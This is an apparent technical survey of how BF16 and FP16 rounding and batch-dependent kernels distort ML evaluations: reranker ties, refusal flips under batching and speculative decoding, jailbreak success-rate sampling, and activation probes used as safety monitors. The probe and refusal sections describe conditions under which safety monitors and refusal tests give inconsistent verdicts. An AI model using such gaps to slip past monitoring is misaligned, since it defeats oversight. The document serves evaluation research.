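| BF16, last step in FP32 | 9.75 | 84.1 | 483.8 |
| FP16 | 9.78 | 95.1 | 712.7 |
| FP16, last step in FP32 | 9.95 | 97.4 | 864.6 |
| FP32 | 9.99 | 99.9 | 998.7 |

Ties matter most when they span a metric's cutoff. Suppose document A ranks first, and B, C and D tie for the next three places. Only C and D are relevant, and the metric is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top three. Two of the tied documents will be in the top three. The score is 1 if they are C and D, and 0.5 if one of them is B. Random ordering makes the three possible pairs equally likely, so the average score is 0.67 and the range is 0.5.

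The study's tie-aware metrics include this average and range for each benchmark, along with the bias, which is the score under the software's usual ordering minus the average. Closed formulas give these values without trying every order, so they require very little extra computation.

The other remedy is to convert the model's outputs to FP32 just before the softmax or sigmoid. The next table compares two models on 717 English queries from MIRACL, a retrieval benchmark, with 100 candidate documents per query. The metric, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten, and more credit the higher they rank.

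| Measurement | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | gte-multilingual-reranker-base |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 73.53 | 74.14 |
| BF16, ties left in list order | 75.04 | 74.48 |
| BF16, average over tie orders | 68.38 | 74.22 |
| BF16, range over tie orders | 25.59 | 0.97 |
| BF16 with last step in FP32, average | 73.35 | 74.34 |
| BF16 with last step in FP32, range | 1.13 | 0.14 |

An ordinary BF16 evaluation would have ranked the Qwen model first, but it comes second in FP32. On MRR@10, a metric based on the rank of the first relevant document, its score varied by up to 38 points depending on the order of tied documents. The other four models had much smaller ranges, between 1 and 5 points on nDCG@10, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

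The tie-aware average corrects for a lucky list order, but it does not recover the model's own ranking. For the Qwen model, the average is 5 points below the FP32 score because a random order among tied documents is worse than the order the model would have given them. An evaluator can detect the problem from the wide range of scores. Computing the last step in FP32 restores most of the lost order and brings both models within about 0.2 points of their FP32 scores.

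Sorting by the raw logits avoids ties that FP32 scores can still produce, because the FP32 sigmoid also rounds to 1 for logits above about 17.3. The researchers argue that sorting by the logits would work no better, since different 16-bit logits give different FP32 scores, but this is not true of logits that large.

### Why a later conversion to FP32 cannot restore the order

Even with the last step in FP32, the BF16 model produced only 484 different scores for its top 1,000 documents. Many of the remaining ties must have already existed in the logits, and converting equal logits to FP32 leaves them equal.

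The study's sample scores still fall on a grid when the last step is done in FP32. The five highest scores for one query run from 0.99914 to 0.99948, and reversing the softmax gives logit differences of 7.0625, 7.125, 7.25, 7.3125 and 7.5625. These are all multiples of 1/16, the spacing between BF16 values from 8 to 16. FP32 can represent many scores between these five, but the rounded logits cannot produce them.

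To break such a tie, the software has to recalculate the logits from the same inputs at higher precision. The two other retrieval models in the study score a document by taking the dot product of its vector and the query's vector. Converting the vectors to FP32 first reduced the range over tie orders to zero.

Du and colleagues found the same distinction in text generation. They separately tested multiplying the logits by a constant to widen the gaps between them and sorting close logits into bins with a fixed rule for ties. Neither method made BF16 and FP16 outputs agree more often. Recalculating the output layer in FP32 did help, and recalculating the logits of only the top two tokens worked as well as recalculating those of the whole vocabulary. Even the recalculated order can be wrong, because errors from earlier layers remain.

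### Tie-breaking by position

A common rule is to leave tied items in their listed order. In AskUbuntuDupQuestions, a benchmark for finding duplicate questions, the software lists every relevant item before the irrelevant ones, so this rule resolves every tie in the model's favor and gives the highest score that any tie order could produce. On this benchmark, multilingual-e5-large scored 31.3 in BF16 and 29.1 in FP32. List order can also lower a score. On the ten-dataset collection, it gave bge-reranker-v2-m3 43.70 points, against an average of 43.81 over all tie orders.

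In a multiple-choice test, the same rule can look like a preference for the first option. Suppose a model has no such preference, and two of the four options tie for the top score on some questions, with every pair equally likely. A wins three of the six possible pairs, B two, C one and D none, so the tied questions go to A 50% of the time, B 33%, C 17% and D never. If 6% of questions are tied, A receives 26.5% of all answers and D 23.5%. With only two options and the same tie rate, the model would choose the first one 53% of the time.

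Ties can cause a similar problem in pairwise tests, in which a judge model compares two responses. Evaluators often repeat the comparison with the responses swapped, and count it as position bias if the judge picks the first position both times. But if the scores tie in both orders and the software keeps the first response, rounding alone can produce this pattern. Randomizing the order makes the comparison fair on average, because each response benefits equally often, but the apparent preference for the first position remains.

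Studies of option order break ties in different ways. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of option bias in multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities of the option letters and breaks ties by letter index. In one method in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), the model rates its confidence in each option separately from 0 to 100, and ties are broken with a hash. This function turns details such as the question's ID and the set of tied options into an arbitrary but repeatable choice that does not depend on position, so ties do not favor the first option. An evaluator can also record ties as a separate outcome to keep them available for a later significance test.

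### Safety benchmarks, reward models and judges

Published tie rates for automated graders mostly reflect causes other than floating-point rounding. *IRPM* (2026) reports an average tie rate of 8.2% for a reward model (a model that scores responses) that rated each response on a bounded scale. Averaging eight sampled ratings for each response reduced the rate to 0.47%. The ties came from the limited rating scale, and averaging helped because the ratings varied between samples. Repeating an identical BF16 calculation would usually return the same tie.

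How a benchmark handles ties can greatly affect a model's ranking, whatever causes the ties. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models for video and found tie rates ranging from 0% to 61% of pairs. VisionReward, which tied on 21% of pairs, ranked seventh when the benchmark counted ties as wrong and second when it excluded them.

No published study appears to report how many ties rounding causes in safety benchmarks, reward-model comparisons or judge scores, so it is unknown whether the retrieval results apply to these evaluations. Graders that work like Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, converting logits to a probability in BF16 and then ranking responses by that probability, are probably the most affected. An evaluator could measure the problem by counting equal scores in the original results and again after rerunning the grader in FP32.

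## Refusal tests when the batch size changes

Before releasing a model, laboratories often test whether it refuses harmful requests. If they send the test requests one at a time but later serve the model in batches, the rounding can differ, and the model might comply with a request it refused in the test. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of how often this happens.

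In each study, the same model answered the same prompt under at least two serving conditions, such as alone and in a batch of eight. The models used greedy decoding, mostly in FP16 with vLLM. Kadadekar counted how often the response's label changed, such as from refusal to compliance. The tests also included multiple-choice questions that measure capability. If batching changes those answers as often as it changes the safety labels, its effect is not specific to safety.

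### Real flips and scorer errors

The first study tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 scored rows, each recording one prompt under one serving condition. When the batch size changed, the label flipped on 0.51% of safety rows and 0.14% of capability rows. The safety prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusal training) and questions that test for social bias.

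A program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), which documents the study in more detail, reports that the program missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe. Correcting this error removed 5 of the 49 recorded flips, all from a single prompt.

A reviewer later read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as when a model refused both times but in different words. This lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%, or one row in 600. No second person checked these judgments, so the figure is approximate.

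Scorer errors can easily outnumber real flips when real flips are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the success rate of attacks on a model, and the same formula applies to flips:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true flip rate is 0.16% and the scorer detects every real flip. If it also reports a flip in 0.4% of the cases where behavior stayed the same, the measured rate will be 0.56%, and over 70% of the reported flips will be false.

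Rounding still contributes to these false flips by changing the wording of a response, which the scorer then mislabels. A phrase-matching program always gives identical text the same label, so a flipped label proves that the text changed. Someone has to read both responses to tell whether the model's behavior changed too.

### Why the ratio fell from 3.6 to 0.94

Dividing 0.51% by 0.14% gives a ratio of about 3.6, which seems to show that batching affects refusals much more than other answers. The second study tested this on 15 models, in groups of seven and eight. The table combines the figures from *Technical Report 138 v2* and Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026), which describes the 15-model study in detail.

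| Data | Models | Safety flips | Capability flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 3 | 0.51% | 0.14% | 3.6 |
| Rerun on selected prompts | 3 | 1.68% | 0.42% | 4.0 |
| Second study, first group | 7 | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Second study, second group | 8 | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| Second study, both groups | 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

The ratio of 4.0 in the rerun comes from 27 flips in 1,605 safety comparisons and 5 in 1,200 capability comparisons. It would have been 6.7 with three capability flips and 2.9 with seven. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the comparisons as independent although each prompt appears at five batch sizes.

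The rerun was also not an independent test, because the researchers chose prompts that had flipped in the first study or had scores near the middle of the scale. Most of the original flips were on safety prompts, so a similar pattern was likely to appear again.

Differences between the two scorers may also have inflated the ratio. The capability scorer checks only the letter of the chosen answer, so rewording seldom affects it, but the refusal scorer can misclassify a reworded refusal. Using the reviewed rate of 0.16% instead of 0.51% lowers the ratio from 3.6 to about 1.1. This comparison is rough because Kadadekar reports no similar review of the capability flips.

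The difference between the two rates is less misleading than their ratio. It was 0.37 percentage points in the first study and −0.05 points across the 15 models, so batching had little effect on either kind of prompt. The 15-model figures come from phrase matching without manual review, so the ratio of 0.94 is not a precise estimate either. But the ratio was 1.36 in one group of models and 0.78 in the other, which is good evidence against a general rule that batching affects safety more than capability.

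Another complication is that the appendix to Kadadekar's paper lists TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, as a capability test, while both technical reports count it as a safety test. TruthfulQA supplied 50 of the 470 safety prompts in the 15-model study, enough to affect a ratio of such small rates.

The models differed more clearly, with safety flip rates ranging from zero for TinyLlama to 2.39% for phi-2. The type of safety training had no detectable effect, although 15 models are too few to rule one out. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was the share of its responses whose text changed at all (correlation 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, since a label cannot flip unless the text changes. The measure is still useful because an evaluator can compare responses at two batch sizes without a grader, then examine the models whose responses change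 most.

### Neighboring requests and the direction of flips

In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight, varied which other requests shared the batch, and found no overall effect on safety labels in 14,250 records.

However, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the reviewed flip rate of 0.16%. *Technical Report 143* adds that the server's records confirmed the intended batch sharing in only 2,466 of 11,151 observations, or 22.1%. The result therefore rules out a large effect under the tested conditions, but not one as small as the first study's.

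Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were toward the less safe response. The first version of *Technical Report 143* called the result a "clean null" without mentioning this imbalance, and its publisher later retracted that version. The other studies do not show a consistent direction (see the next table).

| Data | Toward less safe | Toward safer |
|---|---|---|
| First study, after the apostrophe correction | 26 | 18 |
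| Rerun on selected prompts | 16 | 6 |
| 15-model study | 81 | 159 |
| Neighboring requests | 28 | 3 |

The choice of models may explain part of this disagreement. When a model seldom refuses, a change in batch size can turn only a few refusals into answers, but it could turn many answers into refusals. Banterhearts notes that SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the models in the 15-model study, refused only 25 times at a batch size of one.

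Scorer errors could also affect the direction of the flips. According to the paper's limitations section, phrase matching supplied the labels in the study of neighboring requests. If only 27% of that study's 31 flips were real, as in the first study, about 8 would remain. The same prompt may also appear in more than one of the pooled conditions, so the 31 flips may not be independent. The imbalance deserves a larger test, but it does not establish that batching makes models less safe.

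### Removing the flips with batch-invariant kernels

In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 cases whose scores had changed in the first study. Each case ran on an H100 GPU, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Cases | Changed texts | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

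The model, prompts, number format and GPU were the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused the changes. It does not show how many of the 22 flips were real changes in behavior, because making the texts identical removes both real flips and those caused by scorer errors.

The figure of 22 out of 55 also does not estimate how often flips occur, because every case had already flipped once. The other 33 did not flip again even with standard kernels, most likely because the first study ran on a laptop GPU, where different kernels may have produced different rounding errors. Of the 22 that did flip again, 15 flipped in the same direction as before.

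vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists the models on which the developers have validated this mode and says that others may work. An evaluator should therefore check that the mode gives identical text for the model under test.

All four studies used mostly small models and relied on FP16. Flip rates could be higher in BF16, which is coarser. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that the deployed model will use, and including capability questions for comparison.

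### Why another study reports a flip rate of 7.8%

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of several temperatures. At temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests flipped, depending on the model, with an average of 7.8%.

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted and how it graded the responses.

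| | Kadadekar's first study | Larsen at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias questions and others | Harmful requests only |
| What counts as a flip | A difference between two runs | Any difference among five runs |
| Labels for a harmful request | Refusal or compliance | Refusal, partial compliance or compliance |
| Grader | Phrase matching | Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature |
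| Flip rate | 0.51%, or about 0.16% after manual review | 7.8%, without manual review |

Five runs give a label more chances to change than two. If each of the last four runs had an independent 2% chance of differing from the first, 7.8% of requests would flip. The definition matters for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a flip rate of 5.1% even though a single greedy run matched the majority label of the five runs on 98.7% of requests. The two figures come from different judge models, so they are only roughly comparable.

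The third label adds flips between refusal and partial compliance. Larsen measured this effect by combining the results from all temperatures. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips never involved full compliance. Counting partial compliance as compliance reduced the rate to 17.8%.

The judge could also give the same response different labels, because its default temperature was 1.0. To measure this, Larsen looked at requests for which all five greedy responses were identical. The judge gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such requests for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 1 of 643 for Llama. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips were therefore judge errors. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would give mixed labels on about 51 even if the model's responses never changed. The true number is unknown, because identical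 responses may be easier or harder to label than the rest.

Judge errors explain little of the result for Llama, whose responses did vary. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. Larsen used vLLM with a batch size of 32 and no deterministic settings. Larsen doesn't list the number format, but vLLM normally runs these models in BF16, which would produce larger rounding errors than Kadadekar's FP16. The responses could also be up to 512 tokens long, twice the limit in the smaller-model study, which left more opportunities for the text to diverge.

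The results also depend on which requests are tested. Of the 876 requests, 112 asked for copyrighted text, and Llama's labels were unstable on 89% of those across all temperatures. The model sometimes reproduced the text, sometimes gave part of it and sometimes refused. In the 15-model study, by contrast, more than half of the safety prompts were bias questions or came from TruthfulQA, and these do not test refusal.

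The 7.8% figure therefore measures how often any of five labels differed, whatever the cause, not the chance that rounding turns a refusal into compliance.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is another serving method that could affect refusals. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. At temperature zero, the main model should accept only the tokens it would have chosen itself. The draft model therefore cannot change the output in exact arithmetic, but checking several tokens together can change the rounding.

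In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), Kadadekar compared outputs with and without speculative decoding. The main experiment had 16,783 samples from three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, and follow-up experiments added 44,066 matched samples. In one set of 2,859 comparisons, the text differed in 267, but the safety label changed in 10 (0.35% of the comparisons). These labels came from phrase matching, so some of the 10 changes may be scorer errors.

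The draft model's own safety did not affect the outputs. Kadadekar trained one draft model to prefer harmful responses, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 93% to 2% when it ran on its own. When it served as the draft for an unmodified main model, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the ordinary draft.

Kadadekar also used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin of 3 percentage points. Of the 27 comparisons, 25 passed. In the other two, both capability scores were at the maximum, so the difference was zero but the formula could not estimate its uncertainty.

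This null result covers only average scores at temperature zero, in one version of vLLM, for two model families. Kadadekar estimates that a comparison for one model pair could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 7.4 to 8.3 points.

The evidence is weaker for BF16. When Kadadekar switched from FP16 to BF16, only 36% to 53% of outputs stayed identical, according to the results section. (The abstract gives the same range as the share that changed.) All nine safety comparisons reportedly passed the test for equivalence within 3 points, even though one had an observed difference of 2.7 points. At the usual 5% significance level, passing with that difference requires a standard error below about 0.2 points, and therefore at least 7,900 paired responses. The experiment had only about 4,000 per model pair across all tasks, so a correctly calculated test could not have passed. The observed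 differences were small, but the data do not establish equivalence for every comparison.

### Should safety tests be deterministic?

Chouldechova and colleagues found nondeterminism while studying attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. They generated 49 responses per prompt from Llama 2 chat models under each of many decoding settings. One setting was equivalent to greedy decoding, so all 49 responses should have matched. For some prompts they differed, and some attacks succeeded in only some of the 49 runs. The researchers confirmed that the variation came from the model's outputs, not their own code. They suggest BF16 arithmetic and splitting the model across several GPUs as possible causes.

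Their main concern is that studies compare success rates based on different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, and an older one succeeded on 31% with a single attempt at each. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, use the same reasoning to argue against deterministic safety tests. If a model has a probability q of giving a harmful response to a request, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is harmful is:

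1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.01 and k = 16, this is about 15%. But if the greedy response is safe, a greedy test records no risk for that request. The paper's table gives one model a success rate of 3% under greedy decoding and 28% with eight samples. The table's caption refers to simulations, so these figures illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) provides better evidence, based on 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Depending on the model, the number of requests with at least one harmful response was 6 to 60 times higher than with a single greedy response. The models' safety ranking could also change. Smaller samples can reveal part of this risk. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), much of the increase in attack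 success occurred between small and moderate numbers of samples.

However, repeated sampling makes scorer errors more damaging. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one "successful" response was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the scorer. The scorer that gave 100% counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and some of the responses were incoherent. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, then after 100 samples it will report at least one success for 63% of the requests that received only safe responses.

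The objection is a sound criticism of relying on one greedy response, but not of deterministic arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the determinism that batch-invariant kernels provide, but these kernels only make the logits repeatable. The software can still sample from the resulting probabilities. An evaluator who records the random seed can draw thousands of different responses and reproduce each one, so a reproducible test can also cover rare outputs.

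Leaving the rounding errors in place would not expose many other possible responses either. They usually flip a greedy token only when the margin is small, so they are unlikely to reveal a harmful response that begins with a much less likely token. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check whether an update has changed a system's behavior. When the batch size changes, evaluators can run such a test by comparing greedy responses to the same prompts and reading the ones whose labels flip. Estimating the risk from a user who can repeat a request requires many samples at the deployed temperature and a scorer with a known false-positive rate.

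## Probes and activation differences measured in bfloat16

Some safety monitors use a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of grading its text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to detect, for example, false statements, deception or harmful requests. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and some developers now use probes to catch misuse of deployed models.

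Developers usually train a probe once, on activations recorded with one batch size and one number format. The deployed model may use another format, and its batch size changes with the load. Both affect rounding, so the probe receives slightly different activations from those it was trained on, even for identical text.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measures how changes in batch size and numerical precision affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in FP32, BF16 and FP16, and recorded activations at four depths and four token positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of a greedily decoded response. The probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or legitimate. Khatri trained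 768 usable probes at a batch size of 4 and tested each one in the model's other configurations.

### Identical prompts

At the last prompt token, both runs have processed the same text, so only the arithmetic can differ. Changing the batch size in BF16 moved the activations of the two larger models by 1.0% and 1.3%, measured as the length of the difference between the two activation vectors divided by the length of an activation vector. In FP16 the change was about an eighth as large.

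The comparison between formats is cleaner for Gemma because all its runs used the same type of GPU. Two BF16 runs with different batch sizes differed by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% between BF16 and FP32. This is plausible if the rounding errors in the two BF16 runs are partly independent. If the errors were fully independent and equal in size, the runs would be √2 times as far from each other as from the exact values. Changing the batch size can therefore alter the inputs to a probe trained in BF16 as much as changing the format.

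The probes were almost unaffected. Their accuracy stayed the same in 74% of 1,392 tests and never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, a net change of five sentences out of 1,066. Khatri also compared individual verdicts from probes trained in FP32 on the last layer and found that 0.076% changed, or about one in 1,300, averaged over all the formats. Changing only the batch size altered no verdicts in FP32, 0.018% in FP16 and 0.143% in BF16, so one in 700 is a better estimate for a model served in BF16.

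The probes were likely stable because few examples were close to their decision boundaries. The noise did not avoid the directions that the probes use, and it was largest in the directions in which the activations vary most. The model's choice of next token was much less stable, and the same change of batch size in BF16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. Near-ties are common in a choice among more than 100,000 tokens but rare in a choice between "spam" and "legitimate".

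### Responses that diverge

Once rounding changes a token, the two runs continue with different text. By the 20th token, changing the batch size had produced a different token in 25% of responses in BF16, 3.6% in FP16 and none in FP32. The table shows how often the probes' classifications changed, pooled over all comparisons. "Diverged" means that the two runs had different tokens at at least one recorded position.

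| Position | Verdicts changed, all | Same tokens | Diverged | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Responses that had diverged by the 20th token made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for 96% of the changed verdicts. Between 12.5% and 15.8% of these diverged responses changed verdict, whichever formats or batch sizes Khatri compared. The arithmetic determines how often the text changes, and most changed verdicts result from the changed text.

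On the examples whose responses diverged, only 0.11% of verdicts changed before the model had generated anything (top row of the table). This is evidence against another possible explanation, that these examples were hard to classify in the first place.

Even the 0.15% for matching responses may include some differences in text. Khatri recorded tokens at only four positions, so two responses that differed at the 7th token and agreed again by the 10th would count as matching.

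In these tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt, so when two verdicts disagree, one of them must be wrong. A monitor that judges whether the response is harmful can correctly give different verdicts on different responses to the same prompt, so the 12.9% figure is not an error rate for such monitors.

For probes applied to generated text, Khatri recommends batch-invariant decoding or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration. Developers who can do neither should measure how often their own monitor's classifications change.

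The results may understate the problem for real monitors because the tasks were fairly easy and the batches were small for a commercial service. Safety monitors usually have to keep false alarms rare on harder material, where more examples are likely to fall near the threshold. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so could not measure how many verdicts would change from retraining alone.

Further training of the model probably harms a fixed probe more than reduced precision does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after further refusal training. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In Khatri's comparisons, reducing the precision of the model's weights changed AUROC by at most 0.05 points.

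### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose that b verdicts out of n change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right. Then:

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

share of verdicts changed = (b + c) / n

Flips in opposite directions cancel in the first formula, as they did on GSM8K. Khatri's flips were close to balanced. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts moved from the first class to the second and 6,813 moved in the other direction. The share of changed verdicts at that token was about nine times the average change in accuracy, compared with twice at the prompt.

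The ratio of flips to net change grows with the number of flips. If F flips go in random directions, the number of correct verdicts typically changes by about √F. On 1,066 sentences, a flip rate of 2.76% means 29 flips and a net change of about 5, or 0.5 points of accuracy. On a test set 100 times as large, the same rate would mean about 2,900 flips but a net change of only about 54, or 0.05 points. Accuracy therefore looks more stable on a larger test set, even though individual verdicts are no more reliable.

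Studies of compressed models have found the same pattern with larger changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), most compressed models stayed within 2 points of the original model's accuracy, but the share of answers that changed sometimes exceeded 5% and reached 13.6%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons and found 145 in which compression left accuracy exactly the same. In half of these, more than 7% of items had changed between correct and incorrect. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question test, 34 answers went from correct to wrong and 34 from wrong to correct. Changes are more likely to cancel exactly on such a small test. These figures also do not estimate the effect of rounding during computation, because compression alters the model's weights.

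Khatri recommends reporting the share of individual verdicts that match between configurations. This measure cannot replace accuracy, because a probe that labels everything safe would score 100%.

### Overflow in FP16

Khatri excluded all the FP16 runs of Gemma-3-4B because the model's activations were too large for the format. The largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504. Anything much larger becomes infinity, and later operations, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, produce NaN ("not a number"). In the excluded runs, all the logits were NaN, as were all the activations at three of the four recorded depths.

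Unsloth's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters produce values that exceed the FP16 limit. Google trained them in BF16 (Badri, *Extending Bfloat16 Support to GemLite*), which can represent numbers up to about 10³⁸.

Rounding leaves an activation close to its correct value, but overflow can produce NaN, which contains no information about that value, and averaging over more examples cannot recover it. The software may also keep running. In Khatri's runs, it kept generating tokens from the NaN logits, so even the finite activations at the shallowest depth were meaningless after the prompt. An evaluator who switches from BF16 to FP16 to reduce rounding error should therefore check for infinite and NaN values before calculating any score.

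### When an activation difference is mostly rounding

A probe uses whole activation vectors, so a 1% error is usually small compared with the pattern it detects. Some interpretability measures instead subtract one activation from another and use the small difference.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, examined such a measure for merged models. Fine-tuning a model on task A changes its weights by a certain amount, and fine-tuning it on task B changes them by another. Adding both changes to the original weights often produces a model with both skills. To measure how the two changes interfere, researchers can compare an activation h in four models:

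interference = h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B) + h(original)

The result is zero if the effects of the two changes add. Suppose the exact activations, in the order of the formula, are 10.50, 10.28, 10.21 and 10.00, which gives an interference of 0.01. BF16 values in this range are 0.0625 apart, so the four numbers round to 10.5, 10.25, 10.1875 and 10. The interference is now 0.0625, about six times its true size, although rounding changed each activation by less than 0.3%.

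Zhu also calculated how much interference each layer creates by itself, giving the same input to the layer's four versions and applying the same formula to their outputs. In BF16, the summary score was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 for all 12 combinations of merged tasks and prompt types, so every merge appeared to create the same amount of interference.

To check this, Zhu repeated the calculation on the same inputs with the layer's weights and arithmetic in FP32. The median size of the result fell to 23% of its BF16 value for one pair of tasks and 14% for the other. The median cosine similarities between the FP32 and BF16 results were only 0.24 and 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Zhu concluded that 75% to 90% of the BF16 quantity was rounding error.

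If the BF16 result is the FP32 result plus noise in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between them should equal the size of the FP32 result divided by the size of the BF16 result. It nearly does for both pairs. On that assumption, the noise is four to seven times as large as the signal.

Zhu attributes the noise mainly to rounding the weights. In exact arithmetic, the weights of the four models cancel in the same formula, because the merged model is the original plus both changes. Once each set of weights has been rounded separately, they no longer cancel, so even a layer with no real interference would appear to have some.

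This rounding noise was about the same for every pair of tasks, which explains the apparent constant. In FP32, the score ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0040, and one pair produced 1.8 to 1.9 times as much interference as the other, compared with only 1.02 to 1.15 times in BF16.

Zhu reports that paired contrasts, the differences between conditions tested on the same prompts, held up in BF16 because subtracting one condition from the other cancels their shared noise. The pair with more interference still scored higher in BF16, but the gap was understated. When signal and noise point in unrelated directions, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. With noise of 0.0100, signals of 0.0020 and 0.0038 would produce totals of about 0.0102 and 0.0107. The order is correct, but the difference shrinks from 0.0018 to 0.0005 and the ratio from 1.9 to 1.05.

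Another of Zhu's results shows that a small divisor can inflate a ratio even in FP32. Zhu removed the interference from the activations of two merged models and compared how much this reduced the interference in their outputs. Across three training runs, the reduction for one model was 14, 337 and 30 times that for the other. In the run that produced the 337, the divisor was only about 0.0001. Without the normalization, the reductions differed by factors of 18 to 52.

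### A steering test that missed its tolerance

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether successful steering recreates the activations the model naturally has when performing a task. In the two cases they studied, it did not. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change in activations, and shortening them to the natural length removed almost all of their effect.

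A supplementary experiment compared each steering vector with a control vector that had the same length and the same predicted effect on the answer. The researchers had required in advance that the lengths match to within 0.001%, but after conversion to BF16 the mismatch reached 0.0098% in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0124% in Llama-3.1-8B. They called the result inconclusive rather than relax the limit or rerun the test. The observed effect of steering was 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama, compared with 0.10 and −0.14 for the control.

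The limit was probably unrealistic for BF16, which can change each coordinate of a vector by up to 0.4%. In a vector with a few thousand coordinates, most of these errors cancel when its length is calculated, but an error of roughly 0.01% is still likely. A mismatch of that size seems far too small to explain the difference in effects. The researchers were still right not to change the limit after seeing the results. A better limit would have accounted for both the precision of the format and the accuracy that the conclusion needed.

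### Comparing the signal with the rounding error

Before interpreting a small difference, researchers should compare it with its own rounding error. They need this comparison even when they know the number format, because some calculations tolerate much more error than others.

Lee (2026) measured this tolerance for gradients, which describe how a model's loss changes when its weights change slightly, in *More Bits Won't Fix It*. On long prompts with medical images, the BF16 and FP32 gradients of Gemma-4-12B nearly agreed in the upper layers but were almost unrelated in the lowest ones. Lee then added random noise to every layer's output in the FP32 run and checked whether the lowest layers' gradient changed.

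Noise of up to one part in a million had almost no effect on the gradients. FP32 rounding errors are about a tenth of that, so the FP32 gradient was a valid reference. With noise of one part in 10,000, only 3 of 10 gradients kept a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original. BF16 activations differed from FP32 ones by 0.3% to 1.3%, which is 30 to 130 times that noise level. Errors of a similar size had almost no effect on Khatri's probes.

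A check that takes less work is to run the same model twice, changing nothing of interest, and measure how much the result differs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of model compression, reran its uncompressed FP32 model with different batch sizes and input orders to count the flips without compression.

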